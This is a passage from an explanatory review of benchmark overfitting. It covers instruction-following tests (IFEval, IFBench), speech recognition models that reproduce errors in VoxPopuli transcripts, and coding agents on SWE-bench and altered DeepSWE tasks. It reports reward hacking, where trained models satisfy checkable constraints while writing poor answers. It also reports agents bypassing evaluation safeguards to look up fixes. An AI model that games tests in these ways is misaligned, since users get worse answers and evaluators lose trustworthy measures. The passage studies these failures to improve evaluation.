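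The difference behind that conclusion is very small. The simplification model had three fewer matrices in the range than the baseline, out of 224, if the count covers seven matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, which fits the reported percentages. Changing the learning rate had a much larger effect, leaving only 61.2% of matrices in the range. The researchers also found irregular values in the deeper layers of the simplification model, which is better evidence of a lasting difference, but they report only one run of each condition.

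It is also unclear how such marks relate to benchmarks. Neither repetition nor simplification imitated a real benchmark, and the researchers do not report benchmark scores for the four models. In a separate experiment, they removed repeated prompts from a training dataset that included images. Scores improved in four of five test categories, even though the share of matrices in the supposedly healthy range fell from 61.6% to 58.9%.

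Zou and colleagues then compared released models that handle both images and text. AndesVL-4B did well at reading documents and charts but scored only 27.1 on MathVision, a test of mathematics with images, compared with 51.6 for Qwen3-VL-4B. Its weights had also changed much less from the base model that both developers started from. The researchers consider this consistent with narrow training but stress that it is only a correlation. InternVL3.5-4B does not fit this interpretation well, because most of its weights had changed about as little as AndesVL's, yet it scored 54.4 on MathVision. For now, testing a model on unfamiliar tasks is a better way to find out how narrow its training was than measuring how much its weights changed.

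### Whether practising common tasks is enough

One objection is that shallow generalisation may not matter much in practice. If developers include every common task in the training data, users will mostly ask for things the model was trained on. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* calls this objection fundamental and accepts that it is valid, but argues that developers should then say openly that they have given up the usual separation between training and test data. It adds that filling the gaps between training examples, even perfectly, may not be equivalent in practice to handling new kinds of problem.

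The strength of the reply depends on why people care about the score. A model that has seen a hundred functions for the volume of a sphere is useful to someone who needs one. In this respect MBPP is like the tests that Koretz considered worth teaching to even though they overstated achievement. But few people need a model to solve computer-generated murder mysteries. A high score on MuSR is interesting as evidence that the model can reason from scattered evidence in a long text, and most of that value is lost if the skill is limited to MuSR's mysteries.

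The reply also assumes that developers can cover common tasks thoroughly enough. Real requests often combine a familiar task with unfamiliar details, and the Factory-GSM result suggests that a change of setting alone can hurt a narrowly trained model. Developers would then have to cover settings as well as tasks, which is a much larger job. Users might also have trouble telling when a request went beyond the model's training, since the model would answer fluently either way.

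However, practice on a very wide range of tasks may itself produce more general ability. The strongest models in the GSM1k comparison had probably seen many arithmetic problems, perhaps including the test questions, and they solved new ones just as well. The experiments with duplicates trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a narrow set of examples, so they can't show how far a much larger model would generalise from broader practice. The researchers who ran the Olmo 3 search claim that duplicates account for some unknown part of the progress on benchmarks, and they warn against reading their results as proof that this progress is illusory.

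## Following instructions: from a fixed list of constraints to new ones

Research on instruction following offers some evidence on whether more varied training transfers further. Developers first trained models on a short published list of instructions, and researchers later tried a longer, more varied one. In both cases, they also tested the models on instructions not on the list.

### What IFEval checks

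People often attach constraints to a request, such as a word limit. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built from constraints that a short program can check. Its 541 prompts draw on a list of 25 kinds of constraint, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas.

One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, and adds "Use less than 487 words." The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. A program counts the words and marks the response as correct because there are far fewer than 487. It doesn't check the name or the date, so a wrong or irrelevant answer under the limit would also pass.

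A prompt with several constraints counts as passed only if the response meets all of them. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also checks versions with the bold or italic markers, the first line or the last line removed, because a response may comply except for an opening like "Sure, here it is:". In 2023, GPT-4 passed 76.9% of the prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

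Because the list is short, a developer can easily train a model on its constraints, for example by adding "use no commas" to thousands of requests and training on responses that comply. The developers of one large model, Nemotron-4 340B, described combining synthetic requests with IFEval's kinds of constraint (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*). By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

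### Tülu 3's unseen tests

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made Tülu 3 in 2024 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) divided their benchmarks into a development set, which guided their choices of data and training methods, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not look at while developing the models. IFEval was in the development set. For the unseen set, they wrote IFEval-OOD, which has 52 constraints that are not in IFEval, such as ending every sentence with an emoji.

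The final 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on IFEval-OOD. Meta's own post-trained model of the same size did about as well, with 80.6% and 26.1%. Lambert and colleagues concluded that models generally overfit to IFEval. The gap between the two benchmarks is weak evidence for this on its own, because the new constraints may be harder. One requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, which most people would find difficult too.

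An experiment with the fine-tuning data provides better evidence. The researchers trained one version of the model without their "persona" data, synthetic examples based on invented characters. These data include 29,980 instruction-following examples with constraint types from IFEval's list, according to *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026). Including the persona data raised the score on IFEval, the targeted test, from 53.6% to 72.8%. The score on IFEval-OOD, the parallel test, went from 18.0% to 17.6%, so transfer was about zero.

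Later stages of training raised the same model's IFEval-OOD score to 24.3%, so the new constraints were not too hard for the test to detect improvement. Training on the persona data seems to have improved the model's handling of IFEval's constraints and little else about how it follows instructions.

After fine-tuning, further training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MATH by 12 points, but its score on DeepMind Mathematics, one of the unseen tests, rose by only 3. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models had begun to use it on DeepMind Mathematics too. This often disrupted their working and prevented the scoring program from finding their answers. The change in format may therefore have hidden some of their mathematical ability.

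### How IFBench chose new constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Tülu 3, then built IFBench, which has 58 constraints and 300 prompts. They collected some constraints by asking users of language models what they had tried, and wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying. They kept the ones that a Python function could easily check and added most of them to unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. People checked that each constraint made sense with its request. IFBench isn't fully independent of IFEval-OOD, because it includes all six constraints that Lambert and colleagues give as examples.

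Ai2's leaderboard for IFBench shows large drops from IFEval. Scores are percentages.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 95.0 | 69.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91.3 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 86.3 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 85.6 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 52.3 |

Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the drops as overfitting to IFEval, but they deliberately included difficult constraints in IFBench, so some of each drop probably reflects difficulty. The change in the order of the models is more informative because a uniform difference in difficulty would not explain it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest IFEval score of the six models but the second-highest IFBench score. This suggests that some of what raises IFEval scores doesn't help on IFBench, although Gemini's low IFEval score could have another cause, such as a formatting habit that IFEval penalises.

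### Training on more kinds of constraint

To find out what would help models with new constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 training constraints, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. They used reinforcement learning, with a program that rewarded each response for the constraints it met. In a version of Tülu 3 8B that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, this training raised the IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and the IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. The IFBench gain was larger partly because the IFEval score had less room to improve. The IFBench gain is too large to be luck, since chance typically moves a score on 300 prompts by about 3 points.

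The researchers also varied parts of the training:

- **Kinds of constraint.** They trained on all 29 IFTrain constraints plus between 5 and 25 from IFEval. Using all of them gave the best IFEval score, while IFBench scores depended less on how many IFEval constraints they added.
- **Constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.
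- **Ranges of values.** For a limit on the number of sentences, they might train with limits between 20 and 40 and test with limits between 1 and 20. Models trained this way did worse on IFEval than those trained on the test's own range. A wider range that included the test's values worked as well or better.
- **Missing categories.** Leaving out constraints on length or keywords lowered IFEval scores most. Leaving out those on capital letters or format made little difference.

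The results on ranges show how specific this learning can be. A model that has practised keeping to 30 sentences has not fully learned to keep to ten. The results also suggest an easy way to improve training, because a developer can widen a range without inventing new constraints.

None of these experiments directly tests whether more kinds of constraint produce more transfer. Every run in the first comparison included all 29 IFTrain constraints, and the experiments with ranges and categories measured performance on IFEval, not IFBench. The persona data produced no transfer and the broader training produced a lot, but the training method may explain some of that difference, because the persona data were for supervised fine-tuning and the broader training was reinforcement learning.

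Some of IFBench's constraints are close to those in IFTrain. Both lists include a constraint that requires a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, and both include one that requires palindromes. IFTrain has a constraint against using any word twice, and IFBench has one against using any word more than a set number of times. In IFBench, all three of these constraints belong to the "words" category, where the trained Tülu model improved most, from 7.0% to 48.1%. On counting constraints, it improved only from 45.3% to 53.1%. Practice on near-duplicates could therefore explain some of the apparent transfer.

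### Meeting the constraint but neglecting the task

A constraint can conflict with the request it accompanies. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that must not use any word twice. Models trained with their method tended to prioritise the constraint over the request. In an extreme case, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, with constraints on length, keywords and highlighting. The model wrote the required keywords in bold over and over.

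To measure this effect, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered the requests with the constraints removed. It rated the original Tülu model above the trained one on both benchmarks. After training, the model's score also fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's responses to ordinary requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

The ratings are a little unfair to the trained model, because the original model may have scored higher by ignoring the constraints. A recipe with no repeated words, for example, will be worse than an ordinary one. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, controlled for this in a follow-up with three models, two of which they trained both with and without written reasoning. On prompts where a model had met the constraints both before and after training, the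 quality of its response still fell by an average of 1.26 points on a ten-point scale, so the constraints alone are unlikely to explain the fall.

Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on three broader benchmarks, which use written criteria to assess the content of a response as well as its form. They compared training that rewarded only the constraints with training that added a bonus meant to protect quality. A language model rated quality, and the table gives averages over the five settings.

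| | Before training | Constraint reward only | With quality bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench score | 27.0% | 44.9% | 34.6% |
| Response quality (1–10) | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Broader measures improved | – | 14 of 45 | 40 of 45 |

Training on constraints alone raised IFBench scores by 18 points but improved fewer than a third of the broader measures. The gains were most consistent on a measure of formatting, which is close to what the models had practised. The larger Qwen model was a partial exception, improving on six of its nine measures with written reasoning.

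The training seems to have changed both how well the models can meet constraints and what they tend to do when a constraint competes with the request. In Messick's terms, IFEval and IFBench underrepresent the construct, because someone who sets a word limit still wants an answer. If the reward doesn't include the quality of the answer, a model can increase its reward by writing worse answers. Yoon and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

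Their bonus depends on the probability the original model assigns to a response given only the request. Before training, the original model answers each request with and without the constraints, and the probabilities of those two answers set a lower and an upper limit. A response that meets at least one constraint earns the bonus if its probability is between the limits. It earns no bonus above the upper limit, because rewarding high probability without a limit led a model to write long, repetitive responses.

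Pyatkin and colleagues had tried to solve the same problem by adding a reward from a model trained to judge responses. This brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score reached only 30%, losing about three quarters of its earlier gain.

### IFBench scores in 2026

Scores on IFBench have risen considerably since 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3% on its results page, *IFBench Benchmark*. In May 2026, Ai2 reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis's general index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that most labs do not concentrate on complex instruction following, and that training for coding or tool use rarely improves it.

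A model with a higher score isn't necessarily better at following instructions as users understand them. Yoon and colleagues found that leading models with higher IFBench scores tended to give lower-quality answers to the requests. When a prompt required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This satisfied the constraint, but three AI judges gave it an average of 2 out of 10. They gave the model's answer to the same request without the constraint an average of 9.33. Some of the differences between model families may therefore reflect how they balance the constraint against the request, as well as how capable they are.

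IFBench may also stop being a parallel test, because its constraints and a related training set are now public. Researchers still treat it as a test of new constraints, as in *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026). *LIFT* (2026) proposes a benchmark with some constraints on what a response must contain and others that apply to only part of it. These constraints should make the benchmark harder to pass with an empty answer.

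### How much depends on breadth

Training on more varied constraints probably helps models follow unfamiliar ones. The gain on IFBench is large, and Pyatkin and colleagues obtained high scores with models from three families. However, the evidence that variety caused the gain is only moderate, because the training method also changed and some test constraints resembled the training ones. A more direct experiment would train separate models on 10, 25 and 54 kinds of constraint, with the same method and number of examples, and test them on constraints unlike any of these.

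Even with broad practice, most of the gain was on constraints that a program could check, so the generalisation was wider but still shallow. The evidence about the reward is better, because Yoon and colleagues used the same prompts and constraints with and without the bonus. With the bonus, the models gained less on IFBench but improved on almost all the broader measures. Whether targeted practice transfers therefore depends on both what the training rewards and how varied the practice is.

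## Speech recognition models that change behaviour on benchmark recordings

Speech recognition benchmarks score a model by comparing its text with a stored transcript. Some of these transcripts are wrong, so a model can raise its score by reproducing the errors. A model that wrote down only what the speaker said would rarely make the same mistakes, so researchers can use the errors to check whether a model's score came from transcribing the speech or from matching the benchmark's transcripts.

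### Word error rate and faulty transcripts

Automatic speech recognition, or ASR, turns recorded speech into text. A benchmark for it consists of recordings with a *reference transcript* for each, and the usual metric is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the reference.

Suppose a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President, the vote is on Tuesday", but the reference transcript omits "Thank you", leaving seven words. A model that transcribes the whole sentence correctly is counted as adding two words, which gives it an error rate of 29%, while a model that omits "Thank you" has an error rate of 0%.

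VoxPopuli is a widely used benchmark of recordings from the European Parliament, and its English reference transcripts systematically omit the speaker's opening thanks. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* that errors affect roughly 3% of the words in these transcripts. A perfect transcriber would therefore have an error rate of about 3%, and a model could get below that only by reproducing some of the errors.

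Many developers report results on the Open ASR Leaderboard, hosted by the AI company Hugging Face. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) describes separate rankings for English, five other European languages and long recordings. Before scoring, the leaderboard's software removes capitalisation and punctuation so that models don't lose points over style. Developers of earlier systems wrote their own clean-up rules for each benchmark. Lebryk and colleagues argue that using one procedure for everyone moved this benchmark-specific adjustment into the models, because a large model can learn the transcription conventions of several benchmarks and choose between them by the sound of the recording.

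Benchmarks can also mislead by leaving out difficult conditions. *Beyond the Lab* (Pind, 2026) describes a comparison by George Saon of IBM in which error rates on the same meetings were about 2.5 to 4 times as high with distant microphones as with close ones. More varied recordings would help with this, but they would not stop a model from reproducing errors in the reference transcripts, which distorts the score even for conditions the benchmark covers.

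### Three probes

Lebryk and most of his co-authors work at Hume AI, a company that makes and evaluates voice AI. They tested 11 open models from developers including OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere. In each of their three probes, the recording gives a model no good basis for producing exactly what the reference transcript contains.

The first probe uses errors already in the reference transcripts. Checking every clip by hand would have been expensive, so the researchers formed a panel from four of the models whose text closely matched the sounds in the recordings. They counted a reference as wrong wherever all four models contradicted it in the same way. This gave 1,113 errors in 745 clips, or 40% of the clips in the English test set. In a subset that people had annotated, the annotators had also marked 93% of the errors the panel flagged. A panel member could never reproduce an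 error it had helped to flag, so the researchers scored each member on errors flagged by the other three.

In one clip, the speaker audibly begins "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript starts at "Mr President". Six of the 11 models left out "Thank you", according to the transcripts that Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird published with *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*.

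For the second probe, the researchers took recordings with correct transcripts and silenced a number in each. A faithful model should leave the number out, or at least rarely produce the right one. But when they silenced the year in a clip about the "2011 draft budget", one model still wrote 2011. They chose numbers because these are usually hard to guess from the surrounding words. They also silenced every other mention of the number in the clip, with a margin of 120 milliseconds to catch any sound at the edges.

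A model might still guess a year correctly from the rest of the sentence. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how much the recording raised the probability of the reference text:

audio lift = (log p(reference text | recording) − log p(reference text | silence)) ÷ number of characters.

The model has the rest of the transcript as context in both cases, but the whole recording is silent in the second. A lift above zero therefore means something in the remaining audio made the missing number more likely.

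The third probe uses words with two spellings and the same pronunciation. VoxPopuli always has "Mr", while LibriSpeech, a benchmark of audiobook recordings, has "Mister". A model that always writes "Mister" matches every LibriSpeech reference and no VoxPopuli reference. The researchers therefore report the lower of the two matching rates, called the switch rate. It is zero for this model and at most 50% for one that chooses at random, so a rate well above 50% means that the model predicts which spelling a recording's reference uses better than chance. The probe is harder with "anyone" and the older "any one", because both occur within LibriSpeech.

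As controls, the researchers collected new recordings from the same sources. They downloaded European Parliament speeches from June 2026, after every model's training had ended, and prepared them using the same procedure as VoxPopuli. For LibriSpeech, they found 14 volunteer readers who had only recently begun recording audiobooks. They also had a private set of 450 conversational clips that could not have been in any model's training data.

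### Results for 11 models

The six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors in the reference transcripts. The other five had error rates of 6.5% or more and reproduced at most 10%. The table gives the percentage reproduced by each model.

| Model | VoxPopuli, errors flagged by panel | VoxPopuli, errors marked by people | New Parliament recordings |
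|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 52 | 12 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23 | 41 | 15 |
| Granite Speech | 21 | 42 | 12 |
| Higgs Audio | 21 | 39 | 17 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 38 | 19 |
| Parakeet | 18 | 38 | 12 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9 | 19 | 9 |
| Moonshine | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Voxtral Mini | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Kimi-Audio | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Whisper | 2 | 8 | 7 |

Being on the panel does not explain all the low rates, because Whisper was not on it and had the lowest rate of all. The other four low-scoring models were on the panel, which might have favoured them. The same six models also have the highest rates when people mark the errors. Every model's rate is higher on that measure, possibly because the annotators also changed formatting.

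The link between a low error rate and reproduced errors is partly automatic, since each reproduced error improves the score. On average, the top six models reproduced about 17 percentage points more of the errors than the other five. If 3% of the reference words are wrong, that would lower their word error rate by about half a point relative to the others. The weakest of the six and the best of the rest are 0.7 points apart, so reproduced errors could explain much of that difference. But they can't explain most of Whisper's deficit. In a table that Cohere (2026) published when it released Transcribe, Whisper's error rate on VoxPopuli was 9.54%, against 5.87% for Transcribe.

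On the new Parliament recordings, the difference between the groups shrinks from 17 points to about 4, partly because five of the top six models reproduced fewer errors and partly because some of the others reproduced more. The sixth, Phi-4, reproduced 19% of the errors in both sets. Among the others, Kimi-Audio rose from 3% to 14%. It could not have learned the errors in transcripts from June 2026, so some of the flagged errors in the new recordings are probably unclear speech or mistakes by the panel. The comparison between groups is therefore more informative than any one model's change.

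The silenced numbers give weaker evidence for most models. On LibriSpeech, the top models supplied about 40% of the missing numbers, and several did worse on the new audiobook recordings. On VoxPopuli, Cohere's model supplied 27% and no other model more than about 15%. Easy guesses do not seem to explain Cohere's result, because its rate rose to 36% on the numbers hardest to predict from the text. When a voice cloned from the new Parliament recordings read the same sentences, the drop in recovered numbers was statistically significant only for Cohere's model and Canary-Qwen.

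Six models had switch rates significantly above 50% for "Mr" and "Mister", and some reached about 90%. Eight exceeded 50% for "anyone" and "any one". The wording of a sentence may explain part of this, since "any one" is a reasonable prediction in old-fashioned prose, as is "Mr President" in a parliamentary debate. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), which contains the team's preliminary results, describes spelling as a broader but less severe form of benchmark optimisation. It also reports that the probes flagged overlapping but different sets of models.

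### Locating the trigger

Lebryk and colleagues tested whether the top six models had simply learned to transcribe some phrases badly. If so, the models would make the same mistakes wherever those phrases occurred. The test kept the words the same and changed other features of the recordings.

They first tested the effect of the voice by having a speech generator read the correct version of each sentence, including any words missing from the reference, in several voices. With clones of speakers from VoxPopuli's test set, the models reproduced errors at roughly the same rates as on the real recordings. Many models reproduced errors less often with a generic voice. Clones of speakers from the new Parliament recordings often gave results closer to those for the generic voice.

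The clip that begins with "Thank you, Mr President" shows the pattern. Six models omitted the thanks on the original recording, five on a clone of the same speaker's voice, and none on a generic voice. On a clone of a new Parliament speaker's voice, only Phi-4 omitted them, as its results in the table would suggest.

The voice also affected the results for the silenced numbers. Cohere's model had an average audio lift of 1.52 per character on real VoxPopuli recordings and 0.54 when a generic voice read the same sentences. For a four-character number such as 2011, those lifts would multiply its probability by about 440 and 9. The words after the gap could explain the lift with the generic voice by helping the model guess, but they can't explain the difference between the two lifts, because they were the same in both cases. Whisper's lift was higher with the generic voice than on the real recordings,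 so artificial speech does not always lower the lift.

The researchers then shortened each clip to the disputed words, plus one word on either side and a quarter-second margin. If a model transcribes the disputed words correctly in the short clip, it can recognise them, so something in the rest of the recording must have changed its output. The next table shows the percentage of VoxPopuli errors that the top six models reproduced under this change and two others.

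| Model | Whole clip | Shortened clip | Conversation added at the end | Internal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Granite Speech | 21 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Higgs Audio | 21 | 12 | 3 | – |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 9 | 5 | 20 |
| Parakeet | 18 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

Shortening the clips roughly halved the rates for all six models. The other five reproduced 5% to 9% of the errors in the shortened clips, so the two groups' rates were much closer than before.

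Next, the researchers left the clips whole and added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end. Five of the six models then transcribed most of the disputed words correctly, although the sentence containing them had not changed. Later audio can affect how these models transcribe earlier words because they can use the whole recording when transcribing any part of it. Adding eight seconds of another VoxPopuli recording made no difference, so the extra length alone was not the cause.

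The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. The researchers took sentences that a model had transcribed correctly in the cloned voice of a new Parliament speaker, and added VoxPopuli audio at the end. This raised the share of reproduced errors by 4 to 10 percentage points in five models, compared with adding other speech of the same length. With generic voices, it raised the share by less than 2 points in two models and had no clear effect in the rest. So the added audio could bring the behaviour back, but mainly when the voice already sounded like one from the European Parliament.

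Adding noise to the original recordings showed that the models rely on different cues. Moderate noise has little effect on overall accuracy, but it cut the share of errors that Canary-Qwen reproduced from 22% to 3%. The share fell similarly for Parakeet and Higgs, while Cohere's model, Granite and Phi-4 continued to reproduce the errors. A new benchmark made by adding noise to old recordings could therefore reward the same behaviour in some models.

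The last experiments changed the models internally. An ASR model has an encoder, which turns the recording into lists of numbers called activations, and a decoder, which produces text from them. The researchers took 22 new Parliament clips and made two versions of each, one ending in VoxPopuli audio and one ending in other speech. They averaged the difference in activations over the part that both versions shared. This average is a direction in activation space that represents how VoxPopuli audio affects the encoding of the same words.

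Removing this direction from one layer of the encoder nearly eliminated the reproduced errors in Cohere's model, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet. It had a partial effect on Granite and none on Phi-4, and it garbled Higgs's output. Removing a random direction made no difference. Adding the VoxPopuli direction to clips in a generic voice raised the share of reproduced errors from 1% to 11% in Canary-Qwen and by less in Cohere's model, Parakeet and Granite.

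Removing the direction also raised the models' word error rates against the original references but lowered them by 25% to 40% against the corrected ones. So the models transcribed these clips more accurately but scored worse on the benchmark. The panel made the corrections, and the clips all have errors in their original references, so accuracy on ordinary recordings would not improve by as much.

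Some models could produce the words they had omitted even without changes to their activations. Phi-4 and Granite never transcribed the opening words of thanks in a set of VoxPopuli clips. When asked to translate the same recordings into Spanish, Phi-4 included the thanks 61% of the time and Granite 39%.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that the top models can transcribe most of the disputed words and usually do so when the recording lacks VoxPopuli's acoustic cues. In the terms used above for language models, the main change is in answering method, and it appears only with certain recordings. Training on IFEval's constraints, by contrast, lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests. An ASR model only has to associate a kind of sound with a style of transcript to behave this way, so these results don't show that it recognises a test.

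### Where the behaviour might come from

Lebryk and colleagues experimented on finished models and say they do not know how the behaviour arose in training. The possible causes they mention are leaked test data, memorisation and the use of benchmark scores to choose between models.

One kind of leak that could be checked is speaker overlap. In the version of VoxPopuli on Hugging Face, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training set, so a model might have learned how their speeches are usually transcribed. But the top models reproduced 22% of the errors for these speakers and 26% for the others, so the overlap doesn't explain the behaviour.

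Many of the reference errors could still have an ordinary explanation. VoxPopuli comes with a public training set, and if its transcripts also omit opening thanks, a model trained on them could learn to do the same without seeing the test set. VoxPopuli dates from 2021, so its speeches are at least five years older than the new ones, and the microphones and audio processing may have changed since. If so, the models may be responding to older Parliament recordings in general rather than to the benchmark's test clips. Testing the models on recordings from the same years that are not in VoxPopuli would help distinguish these possibilities.

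This explanation fits the silenced numbers less well. A habit of dropping courtesies would not help a model supply a missing year, so Cohere's results may involve some memory of particular speeches. The sound of the recording also matters, since the model did much worse when a generic voice read the same text.

The amount of training data may also affect how many errors a model reproduces. Most of the models that reproduced many errors had trained on less than a million hours of audio, while Qwen3-ASR had trained on 40 million. Benchmark recordings might have more influence in a smaller training set. But the models differ in many other ways, and nobody has trained otherwise identical models on different amounts of data to test this.

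Hume AI has a commercial interest in the finding. In *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, it argues that voice AI needs new measurements and invites companies to have it evaluate their models. But the researchers have published their code, so others can check the results. Eric Bezzam of Hugging Face co-wrote the post about the study, and the Open ASR Leaderboard now has a "Benchmark fitting" page with two of the analyses. The leaderboard had already added private recordings to discourage optimising for the benchmark, as Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* explains.

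None of the models' developers seems to have replied publicly to the study. When Cohere released Transcribe five months earlier, it said that it had checked its audio for overlap between training and test data, and that trained annotators who judged transcripts of real-world recordings had generally preferred its model to competitors. Neither claim conflicts with the study, because a check for overlapping audio would not remove the conventions of VoxPopuli's training set, and a model can be better than its competitors on real recordings even if part of its lead on VoxPopuli comes from reproducing errors.

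## Coding agents on altered versions of familiar tasks

Speech models can lower their error rates by reproducing mistakes in a stored transcript, and coding benchmarks can similarly reward a program for matching details of a stored solution. These benchmarks test coding agents, which are language models connected to a program, often called a harness, that lets them read and edit files and run commands over many steps. To find out how much agents depend on having seen a task before, researchers have made small changes to published tasks. They have also searched agents' reasoning for test details that nobody gave them.

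### How hidden tests grade an agent

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of bugs that programmers reported and fixed in public software projects. The agent receives the bug report and the project's code from before the fix. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gives the example of a date function that fails when timestamps include a time zone. The agent has to find the cause among thousands of files and write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code.

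A grading program then runs tests that the agent has not seen. *UTBoost* (2025) describes two types. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the patch fixes the bug. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and check whether the patch has broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if its patch passes both types.

Another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, gives an agent a task on a Linux computer, such as setting up a server. Its tests check the result, for instance whether a file exists or a service responds.

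Hiding the tests stops an agent from writing code that only satisfies them. But a hidden test may check a detail that the task description leaves out. Suppose the task is to fix a function that crashes when it receives an empty list. The project's programmers made it return zero, and the hidden test checks for zero. An agent whose patch produces a clear error message may have solved the problem just as sensibly, but it fails, while an agent that remembers the original fix passes. Faulty tests and exposure in training are separate problems with separate remedies, but faulty tests can increase the advantage an agent gets from exposure.

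### Why OpenAI gave up on two benchmarks

The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. To make a more reliable version, OpenAI had 93 professional developers review a random sample of 1,699 tasks and remove those with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests. According to *RealSWE* (2026), this left 500 tasks, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and developers soon reported scores on it with most new models.

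OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended dropping the benchmark because leading models had seen some of the problems in training and because some of its tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

That is at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If every correct patch failed those tests, an agent that solved all 500 problems would score about 84%. In practice some correct patches will happen to pass, so a higher score is not proof of memorisation. The audit also provides little evidence about the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models found hard.

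*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) measured exposure directly by questioning models about SWE-bench Verified tasks before they saw the code, revealing each task a piece at a time. Human experts then checked the answers for specific details that the prompt had not yet given. Every model showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. The weakest evidence counted was naming the right file, which a model that knows the project well might work out for itself. But every model recalled part of the actual patch or its tests on more than 18% of the tasks.

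OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. It has 731 harder tasks, some in languages other than Python. Its reference patches average 361 lines, compared with 13 for SWE-bench Verified, according to *SWE-Touch* (2026). But in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version released in October, addresses two problems. Some tasks could grade a solution incorrectly, and agents could bypass the evaluation's safeguards. The researchers repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, stopped agents from looking up the fixes during the test, and began to grade every patch on a clean copy of the system.

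Leading systems now solve almost every task in the new version. It is unknown how much of this success comes from memory, because the projects and their fixes were public before the models were trained. Repairing the tests made the grades more accurate but could not change what the models had already been exposed to in training.

### Small changes to 89 tasks

DeepSWE was meant to avoid the exposure problem. Its 113 tasks come from Datacurve, a company that supplies coding data to AI developers, and cover 91 open-source projects in five languages. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says Datacurve's programmers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the projects. Models therefore had no old fixes to remember. The tests check what the program does, not how the agent wrote it. However, the tasks have since become public, so developers can now train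 for them.

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo built MaxxBench (2026) to test how well coding agents handle altered versions of familiar tasks. They changed the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the solutions and tests to match. They reported that small changes like the filename rule sharply reduced many agents' scores.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two recent models, using the same harness for both versions of each task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 75.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% at the altered ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell by 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. Each model had four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one, so chance variation between attempts would typically move each drop by about 4 points. Both drops are probably real, but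 the results don't show that Kimi depends more on familiar tasks than DeepSeek does.

The researchers take the drops as a sign that leading models may overfit to particular benchmarks. Another explanation is that the altered tasks are harder, since an extra requirement gives an agent one more way to fail even if it has never seen the original. For example, if Kimi met a new requirement in nine out of ten otherwise correct solutions, its score would fall from 83.8% to about 75%, which would account for half of its drop without any overfitting.

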